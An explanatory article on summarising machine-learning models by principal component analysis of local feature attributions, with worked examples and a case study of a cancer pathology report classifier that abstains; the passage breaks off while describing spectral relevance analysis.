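# Summarising a model by principal component analysis of its local feature attributions

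## Local attributions and principal component analysis

Principal component analysis of local feature attributions combines two older methods to summarise how a machine-learning model uses its inputs. A local attribution method scores each input feature for its part in a single prediction. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901, finds the few directions along which the rows of a table of numbers differ most. An analyst computes attributions for thousands of predictions, stacks them in a table and runs PCA on it. This produces a handful of directions and usually a two-dimensional plot, which researchers interpret as a picture of the whole model.

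It is less clear whether the principal components can be read as a summary of the model. They depend on the model, but also on the examples in the table, the method that produced the scores, and the effects PCA has on any table. Telling these influences apart takes some knowledge of each step.

### Explaining one prediction

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x, with features x₁, x₂ and so on, and returns a number such as a price, a risk or a class score. The features may be columns of a spreadsheet, words of a document or patches of an image. A local explanation concerns a single input. For PCA, it must be a list of scores, one per feature, called the attribution vector of that prediction. A feature's score is positive if it pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs.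 In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out that a feature can matter globally but be irrelevant to a given input, or the reverse.

For neural networks, one of the cheapest attribution methods is gradient × input. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. The method multiplies this rate by the feature's own value:

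attribution of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the attribution measures. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, are the amounts that an extra dollar in each investment would add to the final capital. If the investor puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, gradient × input attributes $105,000 to x₁ and $10,000 to x₂, which are the amounts each investment contributes to the final $115,000.

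*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains that gradient × input approximates the effect of replacing every feature with zero, on the assumption that the gradient stays the same all the way (a first-order Taylor approximation). It is exact for a linear model but only an estimate for a nonlinear one. The paper also gives an example of a small network where the estimate fails. Both inputs are −1 and the output is 0.1. Setting both inputs to zero would raise the output to 0.5, but gradient × input gives each input a score of zero, because the hidden unit through which they act is inactive at that point and both gradients are therefore zero.

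Words need one more step. A network receives a word as an embedding, a vector of numbers that stands for the word, so gradient × input yields one product for each embedding dimension. The word's attribution is the sum of these products:

attribution of a word = Σ_d e_d · ∂f/∂e_d

e_d is the d-th number in the embedding, and the sum is the dot product of the embedding and its gradient. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived it by treating the presence of a word as a switch with the value 1 and taking the derivative with respect to the switch. They kept only the magnitude of the result, and they differentiated a training loss, whereas later users mostly differentiate the score of a class. Shrikumar and colleagues did much the same for images by adding the scores of the red, green and blue channels to get one score per pixel.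 In both sums, large positive and negative terms can cancel.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) doesn't need gradients, so it works on any model, including random forests and neural networks. Ribeiro and colleagues apply it to a text classifier as follows.

1. Write the document as a list of the words present in it, each with a switch set to 1.
2. Perturb the document: turn off a random selection of words, run the model on what remains and record its output. Repeat this thousands of times.
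3. Give each perturbed copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, namely exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as local.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the switches, with the closer copies counting for more. To keep the result short, a technique called the lasso first selects K words, and least squares then sets their coefficients.

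The K coefficients are the attributions, and every other word gets zero. For images, the switches control patches of similar pixels, which turn grey when off. For tabular data, a switched-off feature takes a reference value or a value drawn from a suitable distribution, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025). The survey lists instability among LIME's known defects. Because the perturbations are random, two runs on the same input can return noticeably different coefficients. A table of LIME scores therefore contains sampling noise as well as any information about the model.

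SHAP values come from game theory. In Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the starting point is the average prediction, the best guess about the output before anyone knows the input. Revealing the features one at a time moves this guess step by step to the actual prediction, and each feature gets credit for the step it causes. Since the steps depend on the order, the SHAP value averages over all orders. In symbols, with M features and v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known:

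φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i.

Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and its average prediction is 10. Knowing only A changes the expected prediction to 16, knowing only B changes it to 12, and knowing both gives the actual prediction, 24. A adds 6 if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 9. B adds 2 or 8, so its SHAP value is 5. The two values sum to 14, which is 24 − 10. SHAP values always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

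Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only one satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The proof takes v as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, stresses that the choice of v also matters. When a feature is unknown, one can average over the values that are likely given the known features, or over its values in the whole dataset, as though the features were independent. When features are correlated, these two choices can give different attributions. Computation is a separate obstacle, because the number of sets doubles with each feature and passes a million at twenty. For models made of decision trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm, which made it practical to compute SHAP values for entire datasets.

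### From many vectors to one matrix

Each explained example supplies one attribution vector. The vectors for n examples over p features form the attribution matrix, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. In a spreadsheet of measurements, a column means the same thing in every row, such as blood pressure. With text, the columns are the words of a vocabulary, and a word absent from a document gets a zero. A word that occurs several times has several attributions, which the analyst has to merge. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) added them up in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, a study of cancer reports. Images are harder because the pixel in the top left corner may be sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next, so a column of pixels may have no constant meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues encountered this problem and noted that a global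 score for images would need some property comparable from picture to picture.

A summary mainly saves time. Reading 10,000 explanations at half a minute each would take more than 80 hours and would leave the reader with impressions rather than counts. A sample of a few dozen is manageable, but it would probably miss a pattern that affects one example in five hundred.

One could also run PCA directly on the inputs, without a model, but Lundberg and colleagues prefer attributions for two reasons. Raw features come in different units, so the distance between two patients depends on whether weight is recorded in kilograms or grams. PCA on the inputs also does not use the outcome, so an irrelevant feature that varies a lot can dominate the result. SHAP values avoid both problems, at least in principle, because they are all in the units of the model's output and should be near zero for a feature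 the model does not use.

### Principal component analysis on a small example

Suppose a model scores loan applicants, and a local method has produced attributions for two features and four applicants, measured in points of the score. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Income, centred | Savings, centred | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
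|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.47 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −4 | −2 | −4.47 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2.24 |

The analysis first computes the mean vector and subtracts it, then forms the covariance matrix and finds its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The tutorial *Principal Component Analysis* (2016) follows the same standard order.

The first step is to centre the data by subtracting the average attribution vector, (5, 3), from every row, which gives the two centred columns. The rest of the analysis uses only departures from the average, so adding 100 points to every applicant's income attribution would not change the results that follow.

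The covariance matrix records how much each column varies and how far the columns vary together. The variance of the income column is (16 + 16 + 1 + 1)/4 = 8.5 and that of the savings column is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4. Their covariance is the average product of the two centred entries, (8 + 8 − 2 − 2)/4 = 3. The matrix is therefore

S = [ 8.5  3 ; 3  4 ]

with the semicolon separating its two rows. (Many programs divide by n − 1 instead of n. That rescales the whole matrix and leaves the directions alone.)

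An eigenvector of S is a direction that S stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Multiplying S by (2, 1) gives (20, 10), so (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10. Multiplying S by (1, −2) gives (2.5, −5), so that direction has eigenvalue 2.5. The two are at right angles, as the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix can always be chosen to be. Scaled to length 1, they are the components (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first component is (0.89, 0.45), which has the larger eigenvalue. No other direction gives the projected rows a larger variance.

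The numbers inside a component are its loadings, so income has a loading of 0.89 on the first component and savings 0.45. Some authors instead use "loadings" for the eigenvector multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* distinguishes weights, which turn the data into component scores, from loadings, which rebuild the data from the scores. The two sets of numbers are the same in ordinary PCA with components of length 1, but they can differ in variants that force many of them to zero.

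An example's component score is its position along a component, calculated by multiplying each centred attribution by the matching loading and adding the products. Applicant 1 scores 4 × 0.89 + 2 × 0.45 on the first component, which is 4.47 with unrounded loadings, and zero on the second. A plot of PCA results usually shows each example as a dot positioned by its scores.

The variance of the scores along a component equals its eigenvalue. *It's a long way to the top (if you wanna biplot)*, a guide to biplots, uses this fact to judge how much a two-dimensional plot leaves out. Here the eigenvalues sum to 12.5, as do the two column variances. The first component explains 10/12.5, or 80 per cent, of the variance, and the second explains 20 per cent.

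The first component's loadings have the same sign, and it separates applicant 1, whose income and savings both raised the score a good deal, from applicant 2, for whom neither had much effect. The second component's loadings have opposite signs, and it separates applicant 3, who gained mainly from income, from applicant 4, who gained slightly more from savings than from income.

Even an example this small is easy to misread. The sign of a whole component is arbitrary, since (−0.89, −0.45) is just as good an eigenvector, and the first component in the biplot guide's worked example has two negative loadings. Only the signs of the loadings relative to one another matter. A component score of zero means "average", not "no attribution". Applicant 3 scores zero on the first component but has 6 points from income. Rebuilding applicant 3 from that component alone would give the average vector (5,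 3) instead of the true (6, 1). The 80 per cent is a share of the spread in the attribution matrix, not of the model's output or accuracy.

### Other summaries, and three questions to ask of them

The most common alternative to PCA is the mean absolute attribution, which averages the absolute values in each column. In the loan example, this gives 5 for income and 3 for savings. It is easy to compute and chart, but Lundberg and colleagues object that it merges the size of an effect with its frequency. A feature that contributes 10 points for one person in a hundred and nothing for the others gets the same average as a feature that contributes 0.1 points for everybody.

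Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, which chooses a few explanations for a person to read and leaves them unchanged. It scores each feature by the square root of the sum of its absolute LIME weights across all examples, so features used in many explanations count for more. It then repeatedly picks the example that adds the most feature importance not yet covered. In their toy matrix of five documents and five words, two documents cover all but one of the words. This greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage.

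Clustering sorts the attribution vectors into groups. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, criticise submodular pick for not showing how many examples each chosen explanation represents. Their method represents each group by its most central member and reports the group's size. They tested it on artificial data in which one feature decided the class for half of the examples and another feature decided it for the rest. Among 2,000 test examples, it found a group of 953 with 93 per cent of the importance on feature A and a group of 1,047 with 95 per cent on feature B. An average over all 2,000 would have given the two features nearly equal importance, which would have been accurate for almost none of the examples.

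These summaries suit different purposes, and much confusion comes from using one for another's purpose. People use global summaries to answer at least three separate questions.

*Which features does the model rely on?* A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, on the inputs of interest, changes the output. The direct way to check this is to intervene on the feature and run the model again. The mean absolute attribution is an indirect estimate, computed from a table of attributions. A loading is even less direct, because it reflects how attributions vary across examples.

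Component scores and clusters indicate which examples the model treats alike, since they place examples with similar attribution vectors close together. Examples with similar outputs can still be far apart. Applicants 3 and 4 have attribution totals of 7 and 9 points, but they lie at opposite ends of the second component because their points come from different features.

Attributions alone cannot explain a model's errors, because an attribution vector contains no information about whether the prediction was right. The analyst has to add the true labels, for instance by colouring the dots in the plot, or attribute the model's loss instead of its output, as Lundberg and colleagues did to monitor a hospital model. Even then, the cause may lie outside the attribution matrix, for example in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity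 from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3 per cent. After the researchers removed many such words by hand and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent on the newsgroup posts but rose to 69.0 per cent on the websites.

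## A case study: 13,000 explanations of a cancer report classifier

Dhaubhadel and colleagues used PCA on attributions to find out why a classifier makes mistakes. The classifier reads a pathologist's report on a tissue sample and assigns codes for the cancer described. The researchers work at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge national laboratories, the University of New Mexico, and the cancer registries of Louisiana and Kentucky. They released the study in 2025, and the *IEEE Journal of Biomedical and Health Informatics* has accepted a revised version, *Global Explainability of A Deep Abstaining Classifier for Cancer Pathology Reports* (2026). The study suits a close reading because the supplement lists the loadings behind the plots and the cancer types have descriptive names, which make it easy to guess how a word such as "squamous" should affect the classification.

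### The classifier and its option to abstain

Cancer registries record the tumours diagnosed in a region. Many US registries belong to the National Cancer Institute's SEER programme (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results), and trained registrars code the cases by hand. The team had 1,036,784 coded reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. Their network predicts five codes for each report: the site of the cancer (70 classes), the subsite (325), the histology, or type of cancer tissue (599), the side of the body, and the tumour's behaviour, such as benign or malignant.

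The network turns each word into an embedding and slides filters three, four and five words wide along the text. It keeps each filter's strongest response, and a final layer for each task converts these responses into class probabilities. The network accepts up to 3,000 words. The end of a report usually holds the more important information, so the team reversed the word order before truncating longer reports to this limit.

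Each label describes a tumour, but the network classifies one report at a time. A registrar may use several reports and other records to choose a tumour's code, which then becomes the label for every report about that tumour. Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, used reports from the same programme and point out that a single report may not contain the information its label requires. Some errors are therefore unavoidable for any model.

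The SEER programme wanted accuracy above 97 per cent, and an ordinary version of the network reached only 78.6 per cent on histology. The team therefore used a deep abstaining classifier, a design that Thulasidasan and colleagues introduced in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (2019). It adds an "abstain" class that has no training examples of its own. If the network gives the true class a probability p and the abstain class a probability a, the training loss for one report is

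loss = −(1 − a) · log[ p / (1 − a) ] + α · log[ 1 / (1 − a) ]

The first term is the usual loss for a poor prediction, scaled down as a grows. The second is a penalty for abstaining, and α sets its size. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and the abstain class a probability of zero. The loss is then 1.61. If the network moves half of its probability to the abstain class and keeps the other classes in proportion, the loss at α = 0.5 falls to 1.15. For a report whose true class has a probability of 0.9, the same move raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.40. Training therefore favours abstention on reports the network tends to get wrong. A large α removes this incentive. At α = 2, the move would raise the loss for both reports. The training procedure adjusted α for each task until accuracy on the reports where the network did not abstain was between 97 and 98 per cent.

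For histology, this meant abstaining on 78.5 per cent of reports. Only 13 per cent of reports received a prediction on all five tasks. The PCA study focuses on the four largest histology classes in lung cancer and in breast cancer.

| Cancer | Histology class | Reports | Correct without abstention | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Adenocarcinoma | 54,821 | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Lung | Squamous cell carcinoma | 32,012 | 85.0% | 77.1% |
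| Lung | Small cell carcinoma | 17,255 | 89.2% | 58.7% |
| Lung | Non-small cell carcinoma | 8,695 | 39.8% | 99.2% |
| Breast | Ductal carcinoma | 193,345 | 95.3% | 60.2% |
| Breast | Lobular carcinoma | 20,596 | 79.7% | 85.7% |
| Breast | Mixed ductal and lobular | 9,258 | 38.6% | 94.1% |
| Breast | Ductal mixed with other types | 15,323 | 40.0% | 98.0% |

The three classes with the lowest accuracy all overlap with other classes by definition. Adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, for example, are both kinds of non-small cell carcinoma. When a pathologist's wording is ambiguous, the coding rules require registrars to use the specific code if a physician has confirmed that diagnosis or treated the patient for it, and the general code otherwise, so the report alone may not determine the code. With abstention switched on, the model never correctly predicted any of these three classes.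 It made predictions for about 6 per cent of the mixed ductal and lobular reports, all of them wrong.

The abstention method also affects which reports remain. Peluso and colleagues paired ordinary networks with four ways of estimating confidence. On test data similar to the training data, all four reached the target accuracy while rejecting fewer reports than the abstaining classifier. Another method would therefore have given a prediction for some of the reports in the "abstained" plots below.

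The abstract of the 2026 version describes the classifier as currently deployed, and slides from the National Cancer Institute describe a related model in production at 19 registries. That model has a different architecture but also abstains, and it codes 23 to 27 per cent of reports automatically with over 98 per cent accuracy.

### From LIME to gradient × input

*Why I'm not Answering* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2020) was the team's first use of LIME to study abstention. It examined an earlier model, which the team had developed on about 320,000 reports. For each of breast, lung and prostate cancer, they took 320 reports whose site the model had classified correctly and 320 on which it had abstained. They then compared two ways of telling these groups apart: whether a word occurred in the report, and whether LIME gave the word a positive score, a negative score or none.

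For example, the word stem "metast", as in "metastatic", occurred in 47 per cent of the correctly classified breast cancer reports and 53 per cent of the abstained ones, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.11). LIME picked it out in 101 of the correct reports, and it counted against the predicted class in all of them. LIME also picked it out in 154 of the abstained reports, and it counted in favour of abstaining in 109 of those. The p-value for this contrast was about 5 × 10⁻³⁹. Across eight words and three cancers, typical p-values were around 10⁻³⁰ for LIME and 10⁻³ for word occurrence. Word occurrence did better in two of the 24 comparisons, "cancer" in breast reports and "malignan" in lung reports.

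Part of LIME's advantage comes from the design of the comparison. LIME explained the winning class, which was a cancer site in one group and "abstain" in the other. A word that always favours "breast" over "abstain" gets a positive score in the first group and a negative score in the second, even if the model uses it the same way in both. The team also chose the eight words from those LIME highlighted most often, selecting for words that a domain expert would expect to separate the two groups. The very small p-values therefore overstate how much LIME adds beyond a word count.

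LIME was also too slow for thousands of reports. With its default of 5,000 perturbations, repeated runs on the same long report gave different explanations. After rerunning it on hundreds of reports, Dhaubhadel and colleagues concluded that about 50,000 perturbations were close to the minimum needed for repeatable results. The 2020 study had used 100,000. In experiments on film reviews, *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) also found that more perturbations made LIME more faithful to the model but steeply increased computing time.

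At 50,000 perturbations, LIME took minutes per report, and the team estimated that 1,000 explanations would take about 80 hours. Gradient × input took 50 minutes for the same number, which is nearly a hundred times faster. That is 3 seconds per report, although the team also quotes 1 to 2 seconds. The team found SHAP too slow as well.

Their version of gradient × input has one unusual feature. The usual formula takes the zero vector as its point of comparison. In this network the default origin of the embedding space was the first word in the dictionary, an arbitrary choice. The team subtracted the average embedding, c, from each word before multiplying:

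attribution of a word = Σ_d (e_d − c_d) · ∂f/∂e_d

The result estimates how much the output would change if an average embedding replaced the word's own. Moving the origin this way can change every attribution in the table without changing the model.

The team checked the gradient-based method against LIME by counting the reports in which each word had a positive or negative score under each method, for lung adenocarcinoma and breast ductal carcinoma. They judged that the two methods compared well. Because LIME alters the input and reruns the model, the agreement is some evidence that the gradients are meaningful. But the check only compared counts of positive and negative scores across many reports, whereas PCA also uses the sizes of the scores and how they combine within each report.

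### Building the matrix

The team built the attribution matrix, which they call the aggregated local explanations matrix, in these steps.

1. Take the reports whose site the model correctly identified as lung or breast, and keep the four largest histology classes for that site.
2. Separate the reports with a histology prediction from the abstentions. For an abstention, use the class with the next highest probability as the prediction, and compute the attributions for that class.
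3. Sort each group by true and predicted class, and take at most 1,000 reports from each combination.
4. Add up the scores of repeated words within each report.
5. Add up the absolute scores of each word across all reports, and drop the words whose total falls below a threshold.
6. Run PCA and plot the first two components, colouring the points once by true and predicted class and once by the keywords that occur in the report.

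Adding a word's scores in step 4 could cancel a strong positive score against a strong negative one. The team considered adding absolute values instead, but found that a word's scores within one report usually have the same sign. They set the threshold in step 5 by trial and error, to keep the matrix manageable without losing relevant words. A word that is decisive in only a few reports can still drop out.

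The cap in step 3 greatly changes the mix of reports. The abstaining model correctly classified about 40 per cent of ductal carcinoma reports, which would be some 77,000 across the whole collection, but at most 1,000 of them enter the matrix. The cap gives rare errors enough weight to appear in the plot, but the explained variance is then calculated on a mix of reports that no registry receives.

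Dhaubhadel and colleagues used about 13,000 reports for each cancer type, according to their results and supplement, so the lung and breast analyses together used about 26,000. In the abstract, 13,000 looks like the total. At the rates above, gradient × input would need about 22 hours to explain 26,000 reports, and LIME would need almost three months.

### Lung cancer: three rays and the space between them

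The lung matrix has three large components, and the fourth explains less than 2 per cent of the variance. Three words dominate the loadings.

| Word | Component 1 (39% of variance) | Component 2 (30%) | Component 3 (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | −0.86 | −0.20 | 0.26 |
| squamous | 0.40 | −0.79 | 0.39 |
| adenocarcinoma | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

In the plot of the first two components, the reports with a prediction form three rays from the centre, one each for adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and small cell carcinoma. The narrow core of each ray consists mostly of reports with keywords for only that class. This pattern is expected when three words receive most of the attribution and most reports contain only one of them.

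Reports with keywords for two classes lie beside the rays. The keyword for the rival class usually has a negative score, which moves the report away from the rival's ray. For example, before centring, the loadings place a report with an attribution of 1 on "squamous" and nothing else at (0.40, −0.79). Adding "small" with an attribution of −0.3 moves the report to (0.66, −0.73), to one side of the squamous ray and further from the small cell ray. Dhaubhadel and colleagues numbered nine regions, three on the rays and six beside them, and described the six as containing conflicting evidence.

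The keyword colours support part of this reading. They record which words occur in the text, regardless of their attributions, and they show that reports in the offset regions do mention more than one class. It is harder to tell whether the evidence really conflicts. One correctly classified report gives a preliminary diagnosis of non-small cell carcinoma and a final diagnosis of squamous carcinoma. Both are true, since squamous carcinoma is a kind of non-small cell carcinoma. A table with one column per word cannot distinguish this report from one with two contradictory diagnoses. The team attributes some of the two-keyword reports that overlap the rays to such hierarchical relationships.

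They also interpret distance from the centre as the amount of evidence for a classification, and the lack of reports near the centre as the minimum evidence needed for a prediction with 97 per cent confidence. This interpretation calls for caution because the plot shows only the first two components, which together explain 69 per cent of the variance. It leaves out the third, on which "adenocarcinoma" has by far its largest loading. One unit of attribution to "small" moves a report 0.89 units across the plot, whereas one unit to "adenocarcinoma" moves it only 0.51. Adenocarcinoma reports therefore look closer to the centre than small cell reports with equally strong evidence.

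The plot of abstained reports is much less orderly. It contains many more errors, more reports with keywords for several classes, and a fourth class, non-small cell carcinoma, which has no ray of its own. Some of its reports branch off from the small cell ray, and others lie between adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The team suggests this happens because the model treats a general class and its subtypes as unrelated, and because PCA has difficulty when two class names share the word "small".

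The second problem arises before PCA, because the matrix puts every occurrence of "small" in the same column. The network's filters are at least three words wide, so it can respond differently to "small cell" and "non-small cell", but in PCA "small" has the same loading for both classes. PCA can then separate the two classes only by the sign and size of the score or with the help of other words. The obvious one is "non", but it is not among the ten words with the largest loadings on the plotted components.

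### Breast cancer: two rays and a default

In the breast matrix, the first component explains 70 per cent of the variance and the second 17 per cent, so the plot shows more of the variance than the lung cancer plot does. "Lobular" has a loading of 0.96 on the first component, and "ductal" 0.82 on the second. The reports form two main rays, one for each word. In the plot of abstained reports, the mixed ductal and lobular class lies between the two rays, as expected for reports that contain both words.

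The word "mixed" contributes almost nothing to the two plotted components, with loadings of 0.0012 and −0.0006. Dhaubhadel and colleagues still include it among the keywords used to colour the plot, and they say those keywords came from the PCA. The loadings support "lobular" and "ductal", but "mixed" probably comes from the name of the class.

Near the centre of the plot is a group of reports that contain none of the class keywords, yet the model correctly classifies them as ductal carcinoma. According to the team, ductal carcinoma is so common in the data that the site alone is enough to predict it. Ductal carcinoma accounts for 73 per cent of the breast cancer reports. The loadings are also consistent with this explanation, because "breast" has a loading of 0.45 on the second component, with the same sign as "ductal". The explanation implies that the model relies on the word "breast" in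 these reports, but the team did not report testing this by removing the word.

### Errors, label noise and 29 reports

Dhaubhadel and colleagues wanted the plots to explain the classifier's errors, and they name four sources. The first is label noise, where a report in the core of a ray mentions only the class the model predicted but is labelled as a different class. The second is conflicting evidence, which occurs in misclassified reports in the offset regions. The third is too little information in the report for any class, and the fourth is the hierarchy among the classes.

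"Label noise" here covers more than mistaken labels. In one of the team's examples, a report describes invasive ductal carcinoma. The model predicted ductal carcinoma with a probability of 0.57, but the registry's code was mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma. The registrar may have found the lobular part in another report about the same tumour. In that case the code is correct for the tumour, but this report doesn't contain the evidence for it. A report with a clerical mistake in its code could have the same attribution vector, so the plot can't distinguish the two cases. The team accepts that errors on a ray may have several causes.

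The authors directly checked 29 reports, which were all the non-abstained lung reports that the model had wrongly classified as squamous cell carcinoma. They state that reading these reports by hand supported their interpretation, but they mark the result "data not shown" and do not give the number of reports in each category. They describe no similar check for the other lung errors, the breast cancer reports or the abstained reports. For those, they infer the sources of error from position and keywords.

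*In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough check of labels at the Kentucky registry. These labels were simpler, indicating whether a report contains a cancer that the registry must record. Two staff members independently re-read 600 reports without knowing the original labels, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers changed 62 of the 300 "reportable" labels to "non-reportable" and one label in the other direction, so about 20 per cent of the "reportable" labels were wrong.

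In the same study, the Kentucky classifier's output matched the wrong label in 61 of the 62 cases, so a search for label noise among its errors would have missed them. The researchers had tuned it to miss as few cancers as possible, which probably made such matches more common. Errors were still a good place to find bad labels, since Hands and colleagues read 30 of the reports that the classifier had supposedly missed and found nothing reportable in 26 of them. If histology labels follow a similar pattern, many errors on a ray may well be label noise, while other bad labels remain hidden among the reports that the plot shows as correct.

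Most of the error categories also predate the PCA. In 2020, Dhaubhadel and colleagues looked through LIME explanations by hand and described reports whose information about the true label was absent, conflicting or incorrect. PCA let them look for the same problems in thousands of reports and find groups of examples quickly. The PCA is weaker evidence that these problems are the main causes of error, because the team knew what to look for and did not publish a count of errors by cause.

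They propose leaving out training reports with label noise or too little information, annotating reports with conflicting evidence in more detail, and reducing the penalty when the model confuses a class with a related one. They have not tested any of these remedies. The first limitation they list is that they have not shown that the workflow substantively improves training.

Another experiment on SEER reports suggests what more detailed annotation might achieve. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used passages that registrars had highlighted as evidence for the cancer site. Adding 96,679 of these passages to the training data raised a standard model's accuracy from 88.5 to 88.8 per cent, while adding the same number of ordinary labelled reports raised it to 90.3 per cent. A stronger model improved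 from 90.0 per cent to 90.4 with the passages and to 90.8 with the reports. The experiment concerned site, not histology, and did not single out reports with conflicting evidence, so the team's more targeted proposal could still do better.

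## Other uses on trained models: medical risk, images and language models

The interpretations of the cancer plots are supported mostly by the plots themselves. Researchers have also pooled attributions or gradients from medical risk models, image classifiers and language models, and some checked their results in other ways, such as comparing them with established medical knowledge, or changing an input or the inside of a network and running the model again.

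### Kidney disease and mortality

Lundberg and colleagues ran PCA on the SHAP values of a model for chronic kidney disease. Their data covered 10,745 clinic visits by 3,939 patients, with 333 features per visit. The model, an ensemble of 2,300 small decision trees, predicts whether a patient will reach end-stage renal disease within four years. At that stage a patient needs dialysis or a transplant to survive.

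The first component corresponded to the level of creatinine in the blood, which rises when the kidneys filter poorly. The second corresponded to the ratio of protein to creatinine in the urine, a marker of kidney damage. Lundberg and colleagues showed this by plotting the visits by their two component scores and colouring the points by the SHAP values of one feature at a time. Each of the next three most important features also followed one of the two components. They concluded that each marker identifies patients at risk whom the other would miss, and that doctors should measure both.

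The paper's outside evidence is earlier medical research, which had established that the kidneys' filtration rate, which doctors estimate from blood creatinine, and the urine protein ratio are the strongest predictors of progression to end-stage disease. The model's agreement with this research suggests that it learned something sensible. The agreement is weaker support for the PCA, because both markers were already among the model's top features in an ordinary importance ranking. PCA also shows that each marker has a component largely to itself, so the markers' attributions vary fairly independently from visit to visit. PCA always produces components at right angles to each other, so the right angle between these two is not a finding.

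When the team coloured the same plot by predicted risk, the risk rose fairly smoothly from left to right. This is partly because SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so a component on which the largest features have the same sign will usually rise with the prediction.

To compare SHAP values with other attribution methods, the team replaced features in the kidney model's inputs with average or random values and recorded how the output or the accuracy changed. SHAP values did best overall. These tests support the individual rows of the attribution matrix, but they do not test the components. That would require changing the inputs along a component and rerunning the model.

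The team found a PCA plot of the raw kidney data far harder to interpret than one of the attributions. This is consistent with their two reasons for preferring attributions, which share the units of the model's output and depend on the outcome it predicts. However, a plot of attributions doesn't show features that the model wrongly ignores.

For mortality, Lundberg and colleagues clustered the SHAP values instead of projecting them. The data covered 14,407 people examined in a US health survey in the early 1970s, with 79 features each. By 1992, 4,785 of them had died. The clustering first separated the young, the middle-aged and the old. Within these it found smaller groups, such as people with early high blood pressure, young people with signs of inflammation and underweight older people, all of which the team recognised as high-risk groups.

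Clustering the raw data produced fewer groups with a consistent level of predicted risk than clustering the SHAP values did. The comparison inherently favours SHAP values because people with the same SHAP values must have the same prediction, whereas people whose raw records are close together can have different predictions.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, made a more demanding comparison of two attribution methods. They replaced each person's prediction with the average prediction in their cluster and measured how much of the variance in the predictions remained. On census data, where the model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, clusters of SHAP values preserved more of the variance than clusters based on an older method for trees. The same was true of a model that predicts cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease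 from gene activity. But this measure concerns only the outputs, so sorting people by predicted income and cutting the list into sections would score very well, even though the model could have reached its predictions within each section for quite different reasons.

### Clustering heatmaps to find shortcuts

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to find where image classifiers get the right answer from an accidental clue in the data. Researchers name such models after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

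SpRAy starts with a heatmap for each image, which it computes by layer-wise relevance propagation. This attribution method takes the score of a class at the output and passes it back through the network. At each layer, a neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score is spread over the pixels. SpRAy then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, such as 20 × 20, and links each one to its nearest neighbours. If W is the table of links and D is a diagonal table with the number of links each heatmap has, the next step is to find the eigenvalues of

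L = D − W

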